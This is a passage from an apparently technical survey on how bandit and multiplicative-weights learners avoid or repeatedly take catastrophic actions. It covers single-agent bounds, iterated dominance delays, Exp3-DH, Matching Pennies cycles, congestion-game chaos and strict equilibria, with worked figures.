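A rough argument explains the formula. After n trials, the chance that a truly better action would have produced results this poor is about exp(−nD). If the learner then abandons the action for good, it incurs a loss proportional to T with that probability. To keep the expected loss from growing like a power of T, exp(−nD) must fall to around 1/T, which takes about (ln T)/D trials.

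Suppose payoffs are 0 or 1, and the safe action pays 1 with probability 0.55 and the catastrophic one with 0.45. Then D is 0.0201, and the formula gives 688 trials for a million rounds. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, D is 1.76 and the formula gives about 8. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem describes the limit of long runs. In both cases, however, the required number of trials keeps growing without bound as the run gets longer. Under full feedback, a learner with a decreasing learning rate makes a bounded number of wrong choices however long the run is.

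The bound disappears if the catastrophic action is not the best action in any problem in the class. D is then infinite, and the learner need not try the action. A designer who knows that an action is catastrophic can therefore exclude it and still get good performance on the problems that remain possible.

### Uniform last-iterate guarantees

Regret bounds also allow bad choices at any time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learner can satisfy the usual guarantees and still make a very bad choice in a late round. They give the example of clinical trials, where later patients should receive better treatments as evidence accumulates.

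Under the uniform last-iterate guarantee, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that, in every round t, the action taken has a gap of at most F(δ, t). For a near-optimal learner, F shrinks like 1/√t, apart from logarithmic factors. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never takes the catastrophic action again once F has fallen below that action's gap Δ.

Algorithms that eliminate actions can achieve this. Successive elimination keeps a list of active actions, plays them in turn, and permanently removes an action once the data show that it is worse than another. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee of order √(K ln(Kt/δ) / t) for this algorithm. For 10 actions, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the guarantee falls below Δ after about 17,000 rounds, up to a constant factor.

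Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which choose the action with the highest average payoff plus a bonus for having little data, do worse by this measure. The usual bonus contains a factor of log t, so it keeps growing while an action goes unused, and the learner retries every action, including bad ones, infinitely often. A variant called lil'UCB drops this factor and takes bad actions only finitely often, but it can take some of them too late to meet a near-optimal guarantee.

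Elimination stops trying bad actions after a finite time. This does not contradict the Lai–Robbins bound, which applies only to uniformly good algorithms, because elimination is not uniformly good. With probability up to δ, it removes the best action by mistake and then loses a fixed amount in every later round, so its expected regret can grow in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues note, using an earlier theorem, that no algorithm can have both a uniform last-iterate guarantee and expected regret that grows more slowly than T over every horizon.

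The guarantee holds only after the learner has collected enough data on each action. Successive elimination plays all K actions in its first K rounds, so if one of them is irreversible, the probability of surviving the run is zero.

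## Several learning agents when the unsafe action is always worse

When several agents learn at once, each agent's payoffs depend on the others' changing behaviour. If a catastrophic action pays less than some alternative whatever the others do, its probability still falls at least as fast as it would for a single learner. If the action becomes worse only after other agents change their behaviour, its probability can take exponentially longer to start falling.

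Unless stated otherwise, the agents have full feedback and equal starting weights. As before, figures without a named source come from the update rule.

### Dominated actions die out

Suppose agents A and B each choose between a safe and a catastrophic action, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B plays safe | B plays catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.5 |
| A plays catastrophic | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6 |

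A's catastrophic action pays 0.2 less than its safe one whatever B does, so it is strictly dominated. B's catastrophic action is not strictly dominated, because it pays 0.1 less than its safe one when A plays safe but 0.4 more when A plays catastrophic. Once A stops playing catastrophic, B's catastrophic action is always worse than its safe one. Game theorists call such an action iteratively dominated, meaning that it becomes strictly dominated after one deletes other dominated actions, possibly over many steps.

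Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that both kinds of action die out under exponential weights in continuous time. For a strictly dominated action, let Δ be the smallest gap between it and the better action over everything the other agents might do. Each agent keeps a score for each action, which is the total payoff that action would have earned. The better action's score pulls ahead by at least Δ per unit of time, so after time t the dominated action's probability is at most

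exp(constant − ηΔt)

where the constant depends on the starting weights. The other agents affect this argument only through the smallest gap. They can use a different learning rule, or none, and the bound still holds.

By the same reasoning, the log-odds of a strictly dominated action fall by at least ηΔ each round, so the single-learner totals are upper limits on the risk. With η = 0.1, A's log-odds of playing the catastrophic action fall by 0.02 a round, and A plays it about 35 times on average.

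A mixture of other actions can also dominate an action that no single one always beats. Suppose action X pays 1 if the opponent goes left and 0 if it goes right, action Y pays the reverse, and the catastrophic action always pays 0.4. Neither X nor Y always beats the catastrophic action, but choosing between them with equal probability pays 0.5 on average whatever the opponent does. In every round, the average log-weight of X and Y rises by 0.5η, while the log-weight of the catastrophic action rises by 0.4η. The catastrophic action's probability after t rounds is therefore √(p_X × p_Y) × exp(−0.1ηt). Since p_X and p_Y cannot add up to more than 1, this is at most half of exp(−0.1ηt).

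The guarantee weakens if the catastrophic action sometimes ties with the safe one. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm call an action weakly dominated if it is never better than the alternative and is sometimes worse. They prove that either the action dies out or the behaviour that makes it worse does, or both. Suppose B's catastrophic action has a payoff 0.4 lower than the safe action's when A plays catastrophic, and the same payoff otherwise. A plays catastrophic about 35 times before stopping, which lowers B's log-odds of playing catastrophic by about 0.1 × 0.4 × 35 = 1.4. B then keeps playing catastrophic in about 20% of later rounds.

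### Why iterated dominance takes longer

Return to the payoff table, and suppose each agent sees the expected payoff of each of its actions given the other's current probabilities. Let q be A's probability of playing catastrophic. B's catastrophic action has an advantage of g = 0.4 when A plays catastrophic and a disadvantage of Δ = 0.1 otherwise, so B's log-odds change each round by

η × [gq − Δ(1 − q)] = η(g + Δ)q − ηΔ

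They rise as long as q is above 20%, which lasts for about 69 rounds. B's probability of playing catastrophic peaks at about 62%.

After that, the catastrophic action earns less than the safe one, but B keeps favoring it until its accumulated lead is gone. The values of q add up to about 35 over the whole run, so B's log-odds return to zero after (g + Δ) / Δ × 35 = 5 × 35 rounds, or at about round 175. Over an endless run, B plays catastrophic about 169 times on average, compared with about 70 if A had played safe from the start.

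The general rule is easiest to see when the change is sudden. If an action earns g more per round than its alternative for n rounds, it builds up a lead of gn. If it then earns Δ less per round, the lead takes another gn/Δ rounds to disappear, and the two actions are level at round

n × (1 + g/Δ)

Suppose a third action gives a high reward until agents drop this one. It builds up a lead for all n(1 + g/Δ) rounds, and the total time until that lead is gone is longer by the same factor again. L such stages take n × (1 + g/Δ)^L rounds. With g/Δ = 4 and n = 100, one stage takes 500 rounds, five take about 310,000 and ten take nearly a billion.

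A higher constant learning rate does not reduce this factor, because the lead grows and shrinks faster by the same proportion. A decreasing rate can make the factor larger. If each round's payoff keeps its own rate, proportional to 1/√t, the lead after n rounds is proportional to g√n, and the actions are level at round T when Δ(√T − √n) = g√n. The factor is then (1 + g/Δ)², which is 25 instead of 5. Applying the current rate to total payoffs instead keeps the factor at 5.

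A low starting probability can stop the delay at its source. If A starts with probability p0 of playing catastrophic, its expected number of catastrophic choices is about −ln(1 − p0) / (ηΔ_A), where Δ_A = 0.2 is A's own gap. These choices raise B's log-odds by

(g + Δ) / Δ_A × −ln(1 − p0)

in total, compared with a run in which A always plays safe. From even odds this is 1.73, which delays B by about 173 rounds. If A starts at 1%, it is 0.025, which delays B by two or three rounds.

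### The diamond-in-the-rough game

The growth factor is a rough calculation that assumes sudden changes. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, prove that the exponential delay is real for a specific two-player game, which they call "diamond in the rough". Each player has K actions. With K = 3, the payoffs are as follows, before division by a common constant that keeps them within [−1,1]:

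| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −c | 1, −c |
| A plays 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −c |
| A plays 3 | −c, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Higher-numbered actions give higher payoffs, but a player who goes too far ahead of the other incurs a penalty c. With three actions each, only A's action 1 is dominated at first, because action 2 always gives A a higher payoff. Once A's action 1 is eliminated, B's action 2 dominates B's action 1. Then A's action 3 dominates A's action 2, and finally B's action 3 dominates B's action 2. With K actions each, this process takes 2K − 2 steps and ends with both players choosing K, which gives each of them the highest payoff in the game.

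Suppose that action K is safe and all the others are catastrophic. Both playing K is then the best outcome for both players and the only equilibrium, so neither has any reason to avoid it. The only difficulty is that each must learn to play K while the other is still learning.

Wu and colleagues study dual averaging, a family of algorithms that add up payoffs, each multiplied by that round's learning rate, and turn the totals into probabilities. Multiplicative weights is a member. They assume that the learning rates never increase, that c is at least 3K², and that each player sees the exact expected payoff of every action. Their proof shows that player B then gives action K a probability of at most one half in each of the first 3^(K−2) rounds. (The theorem as printed claims that one player gives it zero probability, which the proof does not show and which multiplicative weights cannot do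 from positive starting weights.)

The proof follows the players up the ladder of actions. Suppose that B still puts a substantial probability on its first n actions during the first T_n rounds. Any action of A's above n + 1 then has an expected payoff below −2/(3K) per round, because of the penalty, and its score falls steadily. Even if B changes completely after round T_n, such an action can gain at most K/c per round. It needs at least

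(2/(3K)) / (K/c) × T_n = 2c/(3K²) × T_n

further rounds to bring its score back to zero. Action 1 always has a positive payoff, so its score is never below zero, and until then A stays mostly on the lower actions. That in turn keeps B from moving up. Each stage therefore multiplies the time by at least 1 + 2c/(3K²), which is 3 or more when c ≥ 3K². This has the same form as 1 + g/Δ, with the penalty as the early disadvantage of the better action and K/c as the later gain.

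With K = 20 actions, 3^(K−2) is about 387 million rounds. If every action but the last is catastrophic, player B alone makes at least 190 million catastrophic choices on average over those rounds.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's theorem still holds in this game, where every dominated action eventually dies out. Once the actions deleted in earlier steps are rare enough to leave at least half of the next gap, their proof repeats the argument for a single dominated action. The proof does not establish how long it takes to reach that point, and Wu and colleagues note that convergence rates in continuous time need not translate into numbers of rounds.

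### Letting old payoffs fade

The delay comes from leads built up under conditions that no longer hold, so a learner can shorten it by giving less weight to old payoffs. Wu and colleagues do this in Exp3-DH ("diminishing history"), which is a version of EXP3 and so needs only bandit feedback. Before adding each new payoff estimate, the learner multiplies all its scores by (t/(t + 1))^β. After t rounds, the payoff from an earlier round τ has a weight of about (τ/t)^β. With β = 10, a payoff from halfway through the run counts for about a thousandth as much as a new one.

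The growth factor changes accordingly. The weights τ^β up to round n add up to about n^(1+β) / (1 + β). A lead built over n rounds therefore disappears at the round T for which Δ(T^(1+β) − n^(1+β)) = g × n^(1+β), which gives

T = n × (1 + g/Δ)^(1/(1+β))

With g/Δ = 4 and β = 10, the factor per stage is 1.16 instead of 5. Ignoring noise and the exploration floor, ten stages then take about 430 rounds instead of nearly a billion. The proof for Exp3-DH has a factor of the same form, (1 + 8/Δ)^(1/(1+β)), alongside a term for noise. If β is about as large as the number of stages, the product of these factors over all stages is roughly 1 + 8/Δ.

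Under geometric discounting the log-odds level off at a fixed value, but under Exp3-DH the effective memory grows as the run gets longer. The weights add up to about t/(1 + β), so the accumulated gap keeps growing in proportion to t.

Wu and colleagues define an action as essentially eliminated when its probability is at most ε/(4KN), where N is the number of agents and ε is a chosen tolerance. If all agents use Exp3-DH with an exploration floor proportional to t^(−1/3), they reach this point for every iteratively dominated action after a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game. Apart from noise and logarithmic factors, the bound is

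max(N³, K^1.5) × max(1/ε³, 1/Δ³) × β^1.5

A designer who does not know how many stages the game has can set β to KN, the total number of actions, and the bound remains polynomial.

The experiments compare Exp3-DH with five other algorithms, including plain EXP3 and one designed for low swap regret, a stricter kind of regret. All six received noisy bandit feedback. In a diamond-in-the-rough game with 20 actions and c = 40, the five alternatives completed only 5 or 6 of the 38 eliminations in 100 million rounds, while Exp3-DH got much further. The penalty c was far below the 3K² = 1,200 that the theorem requires, so elimination can be slow even when the penalty is not extreme.

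A second experiment used the market for lemons, George Akerlof's model of used cars whose quality only the sellers know. Buyers won't pay more than an average car is worth, so the owners of the best cars withdraw, which lowers the average and drives out the next best. With 50 or 200 sellers, Exp3-DH again went through these successive withdrawals faster than the other algorithms.

Exp3-DH removes the exponential delay but still produces many catastrophic choices. Its exploration floor in round t is t^(−b)/K, with b between 0 and 1, and the sum of these values over all rounds is infinite. With b = 1/3 and 10 actions, the floor alone makes each agent take each action about 1,500 times in a million rounds.

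### Domination-avoiding agents

A wider class of learners also stops playing iteratively dominated actions in the long run. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, call these learners domination-avoiding. They call an action δ-empirically dominated up to round t if one alternative has given a strictly higher payoff in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any ε, there is a δ such that in every long enough run, the chance that the learner plays a δ-empirically dominated action in a randomly chosen round is at most ε.

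Multiplicative weights with a learning rate proportional to t^(−β), for β between 0 and 1, belongs to this class. Nisan and Zerah assume payoffs in [0,1] and let m be the smallest nonzero difference between two actions' payoffs. In a normal round, the bad action's log-odds fall by at least m times the learning rate. In an exceptional round, they rise by at most the learning rate. The worst case puts all the exceptions at the start, where the rate is highest. If

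δ < (m / (m + 1))^(1/(1−β))

then the falls still outweigh the rises, and the bad action's probability after T rounds is at most a constant times exp(−constant × T^(1−β)).

This limit on δ is the reciprocal of the growth factor, with g = 1 and Δ = m. At m = 0.1, exceptions can occur in up to 9% of rounds with a constant learning rate, but in only 0.8% with a rate proportional to 1/√t.

Domination-avoiding learners include all "mean-based" learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff is well behind another's. EXP3 and constant-rate multiplicative weights are mean-based when tuned to a known horizon, and restarting them with a doubled horizon each time makes them domination-avoiding over an endless run. Multiplicative weights is not mean-based when it scales each round's payoff by that round's rate and the rate decreases, because early payoffs can keep it on an action that has since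 fallen far behind. It is still domination-avoiding, because an action that was ahead for a large share of the run is not empirically dominated for small δ.

Nisan and Zerah's main theorem covers any finite game in which all the agents are domination-avoiding. If repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions removes an action, the fraction of rounds in which agents play it tends to zero. Each deletion must rely on a single better action, so the theorem does not cover actions that only a mixture dominates. The proof works through the deletions in order. Once agents rarely play the first actions removed, each of the next ones does worse than an alternative in nearly every round and so becomes empirically dominated too.

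The theorem limits the fraction of rounds in which agents play the action, but not the total number of times they play it. An action with probability 1/√t in round t makes up only about 0.2% of choices over a million rounds, but that is about 2,000 choices, and the total grows without limit. The theorem covers EXP3, even though its exploration floor guarantees repeated catastrophic choices, and it also covers learners that restart. It doesn't limit how long the action takes to become rare, so it is consistent with the exponential delay in the diamond-in-the-rough game.

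A domination-avoiding learner can run a separate copy of itself for each of finitely many situations and still be domination-avoiding. Each copy adds to the total number of catastrophic choices as another learner would. If each situation comes up often enough, every copy goes through its own dangerous early phase, so ten situations lead to about ten times as many catastrophic choices as one.

Nisan and Zerah study price-fixing. In earlier simulations by Calvano and colleagues, sellers using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, usually kept prices above the competitive level. The sellers captured roughly 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would make. Nisan and Zerah ran multiplicative weights in the same kind of market with 15 possible prices, and over a million rounds prices settled at the competitive level.

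They attribute the difference to what each learner maximises. A Q-learning seller can learn that cutting its price now leads to lower prices later, so it forgoes the immediate gain. Such a learner is not domination-avoiding, and it may keep choosing an action with a lower payoff in every round if the other agents' later responses make up for the loss. The guarantees for dominated actions therefore apply only to learners that compare payoffs round by round.

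### Low regret without safe play

A learner can have low regret and still keep playing dominated actions. Suppose two agents each pick one of two radio channels and decide whether to run a safety check. An agent that runs the check earns 1 if the channels match and 0.1 if they do not. Skipping the check always lowers the payoff by 0.1, so both actions that skip it are strictly dominated.

If both agents skip the check in every round and alternate between the channels together, their channels always match and each earns 0.9 a round. The best fixed action, staying on one channel and running the check, would match only half the time and earn an average of 0.55. Each agent therefore has a regret of −0.35 a round, even though it plays a strictly dominated action every time.

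An agent can follow this pattern and still have a regret guarantee against any opponent. It alternates as long as the other agent does, and after any departure it switches permanently to multiplicative weights. Its regret up to and including the departure is at most about 1, and the usual bound applies to the rounds after that.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that this also happens in well-behaved classes of games, including linear congestion games. In these games, agents share resources such as roads, and the travel time on each road rises in proportion to its traffic. For some of these games, there are learning algorithms whose average behaviour converges at the fast rate of 1/T while every agent plays a strictly dominated action in every round. Each algorithm uses only its own agent's history and has no information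 about the others' payoffs. The result also holds under small changes to the payoffs.

The algorithms in this theorem are chosen to produce the bad outcome, so the result does not show that common learners behave this way, and plain multiplicative weights does not. In the radio example, the odds of skipping the check on a given channel, rather than running it on that channel, are multiplied by exp(−0.1η) each round, whatever the other agent does. This decline follows from the update rule, and a regret bound alone would not guarantee it.

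Swap regret is a stricter measure that does rule out persistent dominated play. It compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. In the radio example, running the check wherever an agent skipped it gains 0.1 a round, so the swap regret is 0.1T. More generally, if a catastrophic action always pays at least Δ less than a particular alternative, then

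number of catastrophic choices ≤ swap regret / Δ

Algorithms with swap regret of order √T therefore make at most on the order of √T/Δ such choices.

Low swap regret gives much weaker protection when the unsafe action is only iteratively dominated. In the diamond-in-the-rough game, Wu and colleagues construct a pattern of joint play that never reaches the pair (K, K), even though each player could gain almost nothing by replacing any action with another. The pattern puts a tiny probability on (1,1), and each successive pair, (2,1), (2,2), (3,2) and so on, is about c times as likely as the one before. A player on a low action could earn a little more by moving up, but there is a small chance that the other player is one step behind. In that case moving up brings a penalty c times as large as the gain, which is enough to cancel the gain on average.

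For K = c = 10, one of the best available algorithms takes about 10¹³ rounds to guarantee that no replacement would gain more than 10⁻⁹ per round on average. Even then, the players may never have reached (10,10), and their combined payoff may be at most half what they would earn there.

### The risk across N agents

Suppose N agents all use multiplicative weights, and each has a catastrophic action that is strictly dominated with a gap of at least Δ. Each agent's expected number of catastrophic choices is at most about p0/(ηΔ) when p0 is small, so the total is at most

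N × p0 / (ηΔ)

With p0 = 10⁻⁶ and ηΔ = 0.01, the expected number of catastrophic actions over an endless run is 10⁻⁴ for one agent and 0.1 in total for 1,000 agents. If the gap is exactly Δ and the agents draw their actions independently, the chance that at least one agent ever takes the catastrophic action is close to 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10%.

| Number of agents | Expected number of catastrophic choices | Chance of at least one |
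|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

To keep the total risk fixed as N grows, the designer can either divide each agent's starting probability by N or have each agent practise harmlessly for an extra ln N / (ηΔ) rounds, which is 691 rounds for 1,000 agents here. The number of extra rounds grows only with the logarithm of N, so keeping a large group safe is practical if harmless practice is available.

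If the catastrophic action is only iteratively dominated, multiplying the single-agent figure by N can understate the risk, because the agents can make one another more likely to choose that action. In the example with A and B, A's early behaviour raised B's expected number of catastrophic choices from 70 to 169.

Correlation between the agents' draws changes the chance of at least one catastrophic choice but not the expected number of such choices. If all 1,000 agents are copies that use the same random number in each round, either all of them take the catastrophic action in a given round or none do. The chance that any agent ever takes it falls from 10% with independent draws to 0.01%. Shared draws are therefore about a thousand times safer if a single catastrophic choice is enough for disaster, but far worse if disaster requires many agents to fail together, as when each serves as a backup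 for the others. With independent draws, the chance that even two agents take the action in the same round is about 1 in 40,000.

Independent draws are close to the worst case, with a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophic choice. Correlation between the draws cannot raise that chance above 10.05%, because the union bound limits it to the expected number of catastrophic choices, which is 0.1005 here.

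Shared payoffs have a similar effect because they make the agents' errors coincide. Suppose each payoff record has a 1% chance of a fault that multiplies the catastrophic action's odds by 100 before the first round. If each agent has its own record, about ten of the 1,000 agents have a faulty one in a typical run, and the chance of at least one catastrophic choice is 18%, compared with 10.5% if all the agents share one record. The expected number of catastrophic choices is 0.2 in both cases, but with a shared record, half of that comes from the 1% of runs with a fault, in which the agents make about ten catastrophic choices on average.

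## Several learning agents when the unsafe action is sometimes better

The guarantees for dominated actions apply only if the catastrophic action has a lower payoff than some alternative, either from the start or after the other agents have dropped their own dominated actions. In many games this condition never holds, because the catastrophic action is a good reply to something the other agents keep doing. Its probability can then fall extremely low and later rise again.

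Figures without a named source are calculated from the update rule. Unless stated otherwise, learning rates are fixed and each agent sees the expected payoffs of its actions given the other agents' current action probabilities.

### How a suppressed action returns

The catastrophic action's log-odds rise by ηg in every round in which it pays g more than the safe one. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to log-odds of −20.7, so the action is back at even odds after

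20.7 / (ηg) rounds

With η = 0.1 and g = 0.4, this takes 518 rounds. The probability stays below 0.1% for the first 345 rounds, then rises to 50% over the remaining 173. Over the 518 rounds, the agent makes about ln 2 / (ηg) ≈ 17 catastrophic choices, nearly all of them toward the end.

As with iteratively dominated actions, the learning rate does not affect how long the action takes to recover from a period of lower payoffs. If the action starts at even odds and its payoff is 0.1 lower than the alternative's for 1,000 rounds, its odds fall to about 1 in 22,000 at η = 0.1 and to about 10⁻⁴³ at η = 1. If its payoff is then 0.4 higher, its odds return to even after 250 rounds in both cases.

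Each return to even odds adds a similar amount to the expected number of catastrophic choices. If the returns never stop, this expected number is infinite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemmas an agent that draws its action afresh each round will take the catastrophic action with probability 1.

### Matching Pennies

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. An operator who can skip a safety check and an inspector who can visit or stay away face the same payoffs if each dislikes wasted effort (the operator's payoff comes first):

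| | Inspector stays away | Inspector visits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator skips the check | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Operator runs the check | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Skipping the check is the catastrophic action. Let p be the probability that the operator skips it and q the probability that the inspector stays away. Each round, the log-odds change as follows:

- skipping the check: + η(4q − 2)
- staying away: + η(2 − 4p)

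When the operator rarely skips, the inspector learns to stay away, which makes skipping pay. In the only equilibrium, both probabilities are 50%.

In continuous time, the product p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) never changes. The logarithm of p(1 − p) changes at (1 − 2p) times the rate of the operator's log-odds, and likewise for q, so the logarithm of the product changes at the rate

η(1 − 2p)(4q − 2) + η(1 − 2q)(2 − 4p) = 0

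The two players' strategies therefore follow a closed orbit. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) restates the general result for zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. In these games, a similar conserved quantity keeps every action's probability above some positive level forever.

A low starting probability gives little protection here. Suppose the operator's probability of skipping, p, starts at one in a million and the inspector's probability, q, starts at 50%. Whenever q returns to 50%, p(1 − p) returns to its starting value, so p is either one in a million or 99.9999%, and the orbit passes through both. At η = 0.1, p reaches 50% after the equivalent of 76 rounds and peaks at 99.9999% after 152.

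With separate rounds, the swings grow, because each update moves the log-odds in a straight line along the tangent to the orbit and lands slightly outside it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, and Cheung independently showed that this pushes play away from such equilibria and towards the boundary, where some action has a probability of zero. Cheung proved that, unless play starts exactly at equilibrium, for any level δ there is a time after which at least one action has a probability below δ in every round.

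An action whose probability has fallen close to zero can become more likely again. Cheung proves this for two-player zero-sum games whose only equilibrium uses every action. If the learning rate is small enough, the probabilities of at least two actions keep returning above a fixed level, and between these returns they fall arbitrarily close to zero.

We can estimate how fast the swings in the inspection game grow by measuring their size as −ln[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]. When the operator is far from even odds, the inspector's log-odds move by about 2η a round, and each round adds about 4η² × q(1 − q) to the measure. As the inspector passes through even odds, the values of q(1 − q) add up to about 1 / (2η), so the crossing adds about 2η to the measure. A full cycle has four crossings, two by each player, so the operator's lowest log-odds fall by about 8η per cycle.

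At η = 0.1, with the operator again starting at one in a million, a million rounds contain about 335 cycles. By the end, the probability of skipping falls as low as about 10⁻¹²², yet the operator skips almost every check for about 2,800 rounds of the last cycle.

If the players respond to each other's sampled actions instead of expected payoffs, chance disturbs the cycles, but play still ends up near the boundary. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) prove in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* that at almost any time some action has a probability close to zero. For expected-payoff play, *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium.

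### Shapley's game

In zero-sum games, suitably tuned learners at least have time averages that approach an equilibrium. This need not hold in other games. Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, study a game that Lloyd Shapley devised to show that fictitious play can fail to converge:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
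| A plays 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| A plays 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by playing the number one higher than the other player's, or 1 if the other plays 3. In the only equilibrium, both players play each number a third of the time.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the time-averaged probabilities fail to converge to this equilibrium. For each action, they track the ratio of A's probability to B's. The largest ratio divided by the smallest grows without limit, so eventually one player almost always plays an action that the other almost never plays. From then on, each player plays almost entirely one action for long spells, each at least about 1.8 times as long as the last. The latest spell always makes up a large share of the run, so the averages keep swinging.

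If one of A's three actions is catastrophic, both the quiet periods and the dangerous ones get longer. If each period is 1.8 times as long as the one before, a period of 1,000 rounds is followed, ten periods later, by one of about 357,000. Going 100,000 rounds without the catastrophic action would then be weak evidence about the next 100,000.

The one exception is when the players have equal, moderate learning rates and identical starting probabilities. They then converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast, but at that equilibrium each plays the catastrophic action a third of the time. The paper also gives versions of the negative result for sampled actions and for bandit feedback.

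### Cycles and chaos in congestion games

Congestion games, in which agents share resources such as roads, always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Agents eventually reach one if they switch one at a time to a better resource, but if they all switch at once, too many can move to the same resource.

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, analyse two agents who choose between two identical servers. A server costs an agent 1/2 if it is alone there and 1 if both use it. Suppose both agents choose server 1 with the same probability x. Its expected cost exceeds server 2's by x − 1/2, so the log-odds of server 1 change by

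−η(x − 1/2)

each round. Near x = 1/2, a small deviation in the log-odds is multiplied by 1 − η/4. If η exceeds 8, this factor is below −1, so the agents overshoot by more each time. At η = 10, the rate in the paper's example, almost all shared starting probabilities lead to a two-round cycle. Solving for it gives an x that alternates between about 85.5% and 14.5%.

If the catastrophe is an overload caused by both agents choosing the same server, it happens in 75% of rounds on the cycle, compared with 50% at x = 1/2. When the two servers have different costs, the paper finds games with cycles of every length and Li-Yorke chaos, in which some pairs of trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again.

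The product of the learning rate and the size of the costs determines the behaviour, so a seemingly extreme rate of η = 10 with costs up to 1 has the same effect as η = 0.1 with costs up to 100.

The linear form of the rule, which multiplies each weight by 1 − ε × cost, avoids these cycles. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that it converges to an equilibrium in every congestion game if all actions start with positive probability and every factor stays positive. They show that the expected value of the game's potential, the function that tracks each agent's gain from switching, falls in every round until play stops changing. The equilibrium can still include a catastrophic action. In the server example, agents with identical starting probabilities converge to x = 1/2 and keep colliding half the time.

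### When use makes an action look more dangerous

*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a rare disaster to a congestion game. A large population chooses between two routes, and a fraction x takes the risky one, where an accident may cause huge delays. The population uses the exponential form of multiplicative weights, but applies it to perceived costs instead of actual ones.

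Each round, the population receives a risk signal of p₀ + p₁x, so the risky route looks more dangerous when more people use it. The shared belief q moves a fraction k of the way towards this signal. The log-odds of the risky route then change by

−a × (x − b + cq)

Here a is the learning rate times the population size, and b is the share of the population that would use the risky route at equilibrium if there were no disasters. The constant c is the severity of the disaster times a factor for the population's aversion to extreme losses.

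Heavy use of the risky route therefore raises the perceived risk, which later drives people away. As use falls, the perceived risk falls too, and people return. The lag is about 1/k rounds. The risky route dies out only if cp₀ is at least b, meaning it looks worse even when empty. Otherwise its share stays above some positive level forever.

In the main example, b is 0.3, c is 500, p₀ is 10⁻⁵ and p₁ is 10⁻³. At equilibrium, 19.7% of the population takes the risky route. Metaxas and Sapsis increase the parameter a and look for bifurcations, which are changes in the kind of long-run behaviour.

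When beliefs adjust quickly (k = 0.865), the population settles at equilibrium if a is low. At a = 14.02, it can reach either the stable equilibrium or a three-round cycle, depending on where it starts. Near a = 15.5, it can reach the equilibrium or either of two chaotic patterns. The boundary between the starting points that lead to each outcome is fractal, so a tiny difference in initial beliefs can change the result. Even after a chaotic pattern loses stability, the population can behave chaotically for a long time before settling. At still higher a, the equilibrium becomes unstable too, and eventually only a five-round cycle remains.

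Under the standard rule, which has no belief variable, the population converges to the equilibrium from every interior starting point up to a = 2 / (b(1 − b)), or 9.5 here, and chaos can appear at sufficiently high rates. Adding the belief variable keeps the equilibrium stable at higher rates, but stability no longer guarantees that the population will reach it.

The average share on the risky route converges to 19.7% in all these cases, including the chaotic ones. If the risk signal is the true probability of an accident, the average accident rate is also the same, at about one in 4,800 rounds. But the number of people caught in accidents differs, because accidents are more likely when the route is busy. A population that alternated between 0% and 39.3% on the route would have nearly twice as many people in accidents as one that stayed at 19.7%.

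### Convergence to strict equilibria

In some games, agents can abandon the catastrophic action for good. In a strict equilibrium, any agent who switched actions alone would do worse. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault, 2024) studies agents who use fixed learning rates and respond to the actions the others actually took.

They prove that for any strict equilibrium, with probability 1, either all agents play it in every round from some point on, or the probability that they play it in the next round tends to zero. If the agents settle on an equilibrium without the catastrophic action, they take that action only finitely many times.

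Play is certain to converge to a strict equilibrium in what the paper calls strong coordination games, where agents have the same actions and earn a positive payoff only if all choose the same one. In other games, play may never converge, even if a strict equilibrium exists. If it does converge, each agent must in the limit be indifferent between the actions it still uses, whatever actions the others draw. Play never converges in Matching Pennies because the game has no equilibrium like this.

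A strict equilibrium can be unsafe. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both follow or both skip a safety procedure, and 0 otherwise. Both outcomes are strict equilibria, and once the agents settle on skipping, multiplicative weights keeps them there. D'Andrea and colleagues simulated this game 500 times from each of many starting points, with η = 0.1.

| Starting probabilities of skipping | Share of runs that settled on skipping |
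|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0% |
| 30% and 30% | 1.0% |
| 40% and 40% | 17.8% |
| 50% and 50% | 49.4% |
| 10% and 90% | 51.4% |

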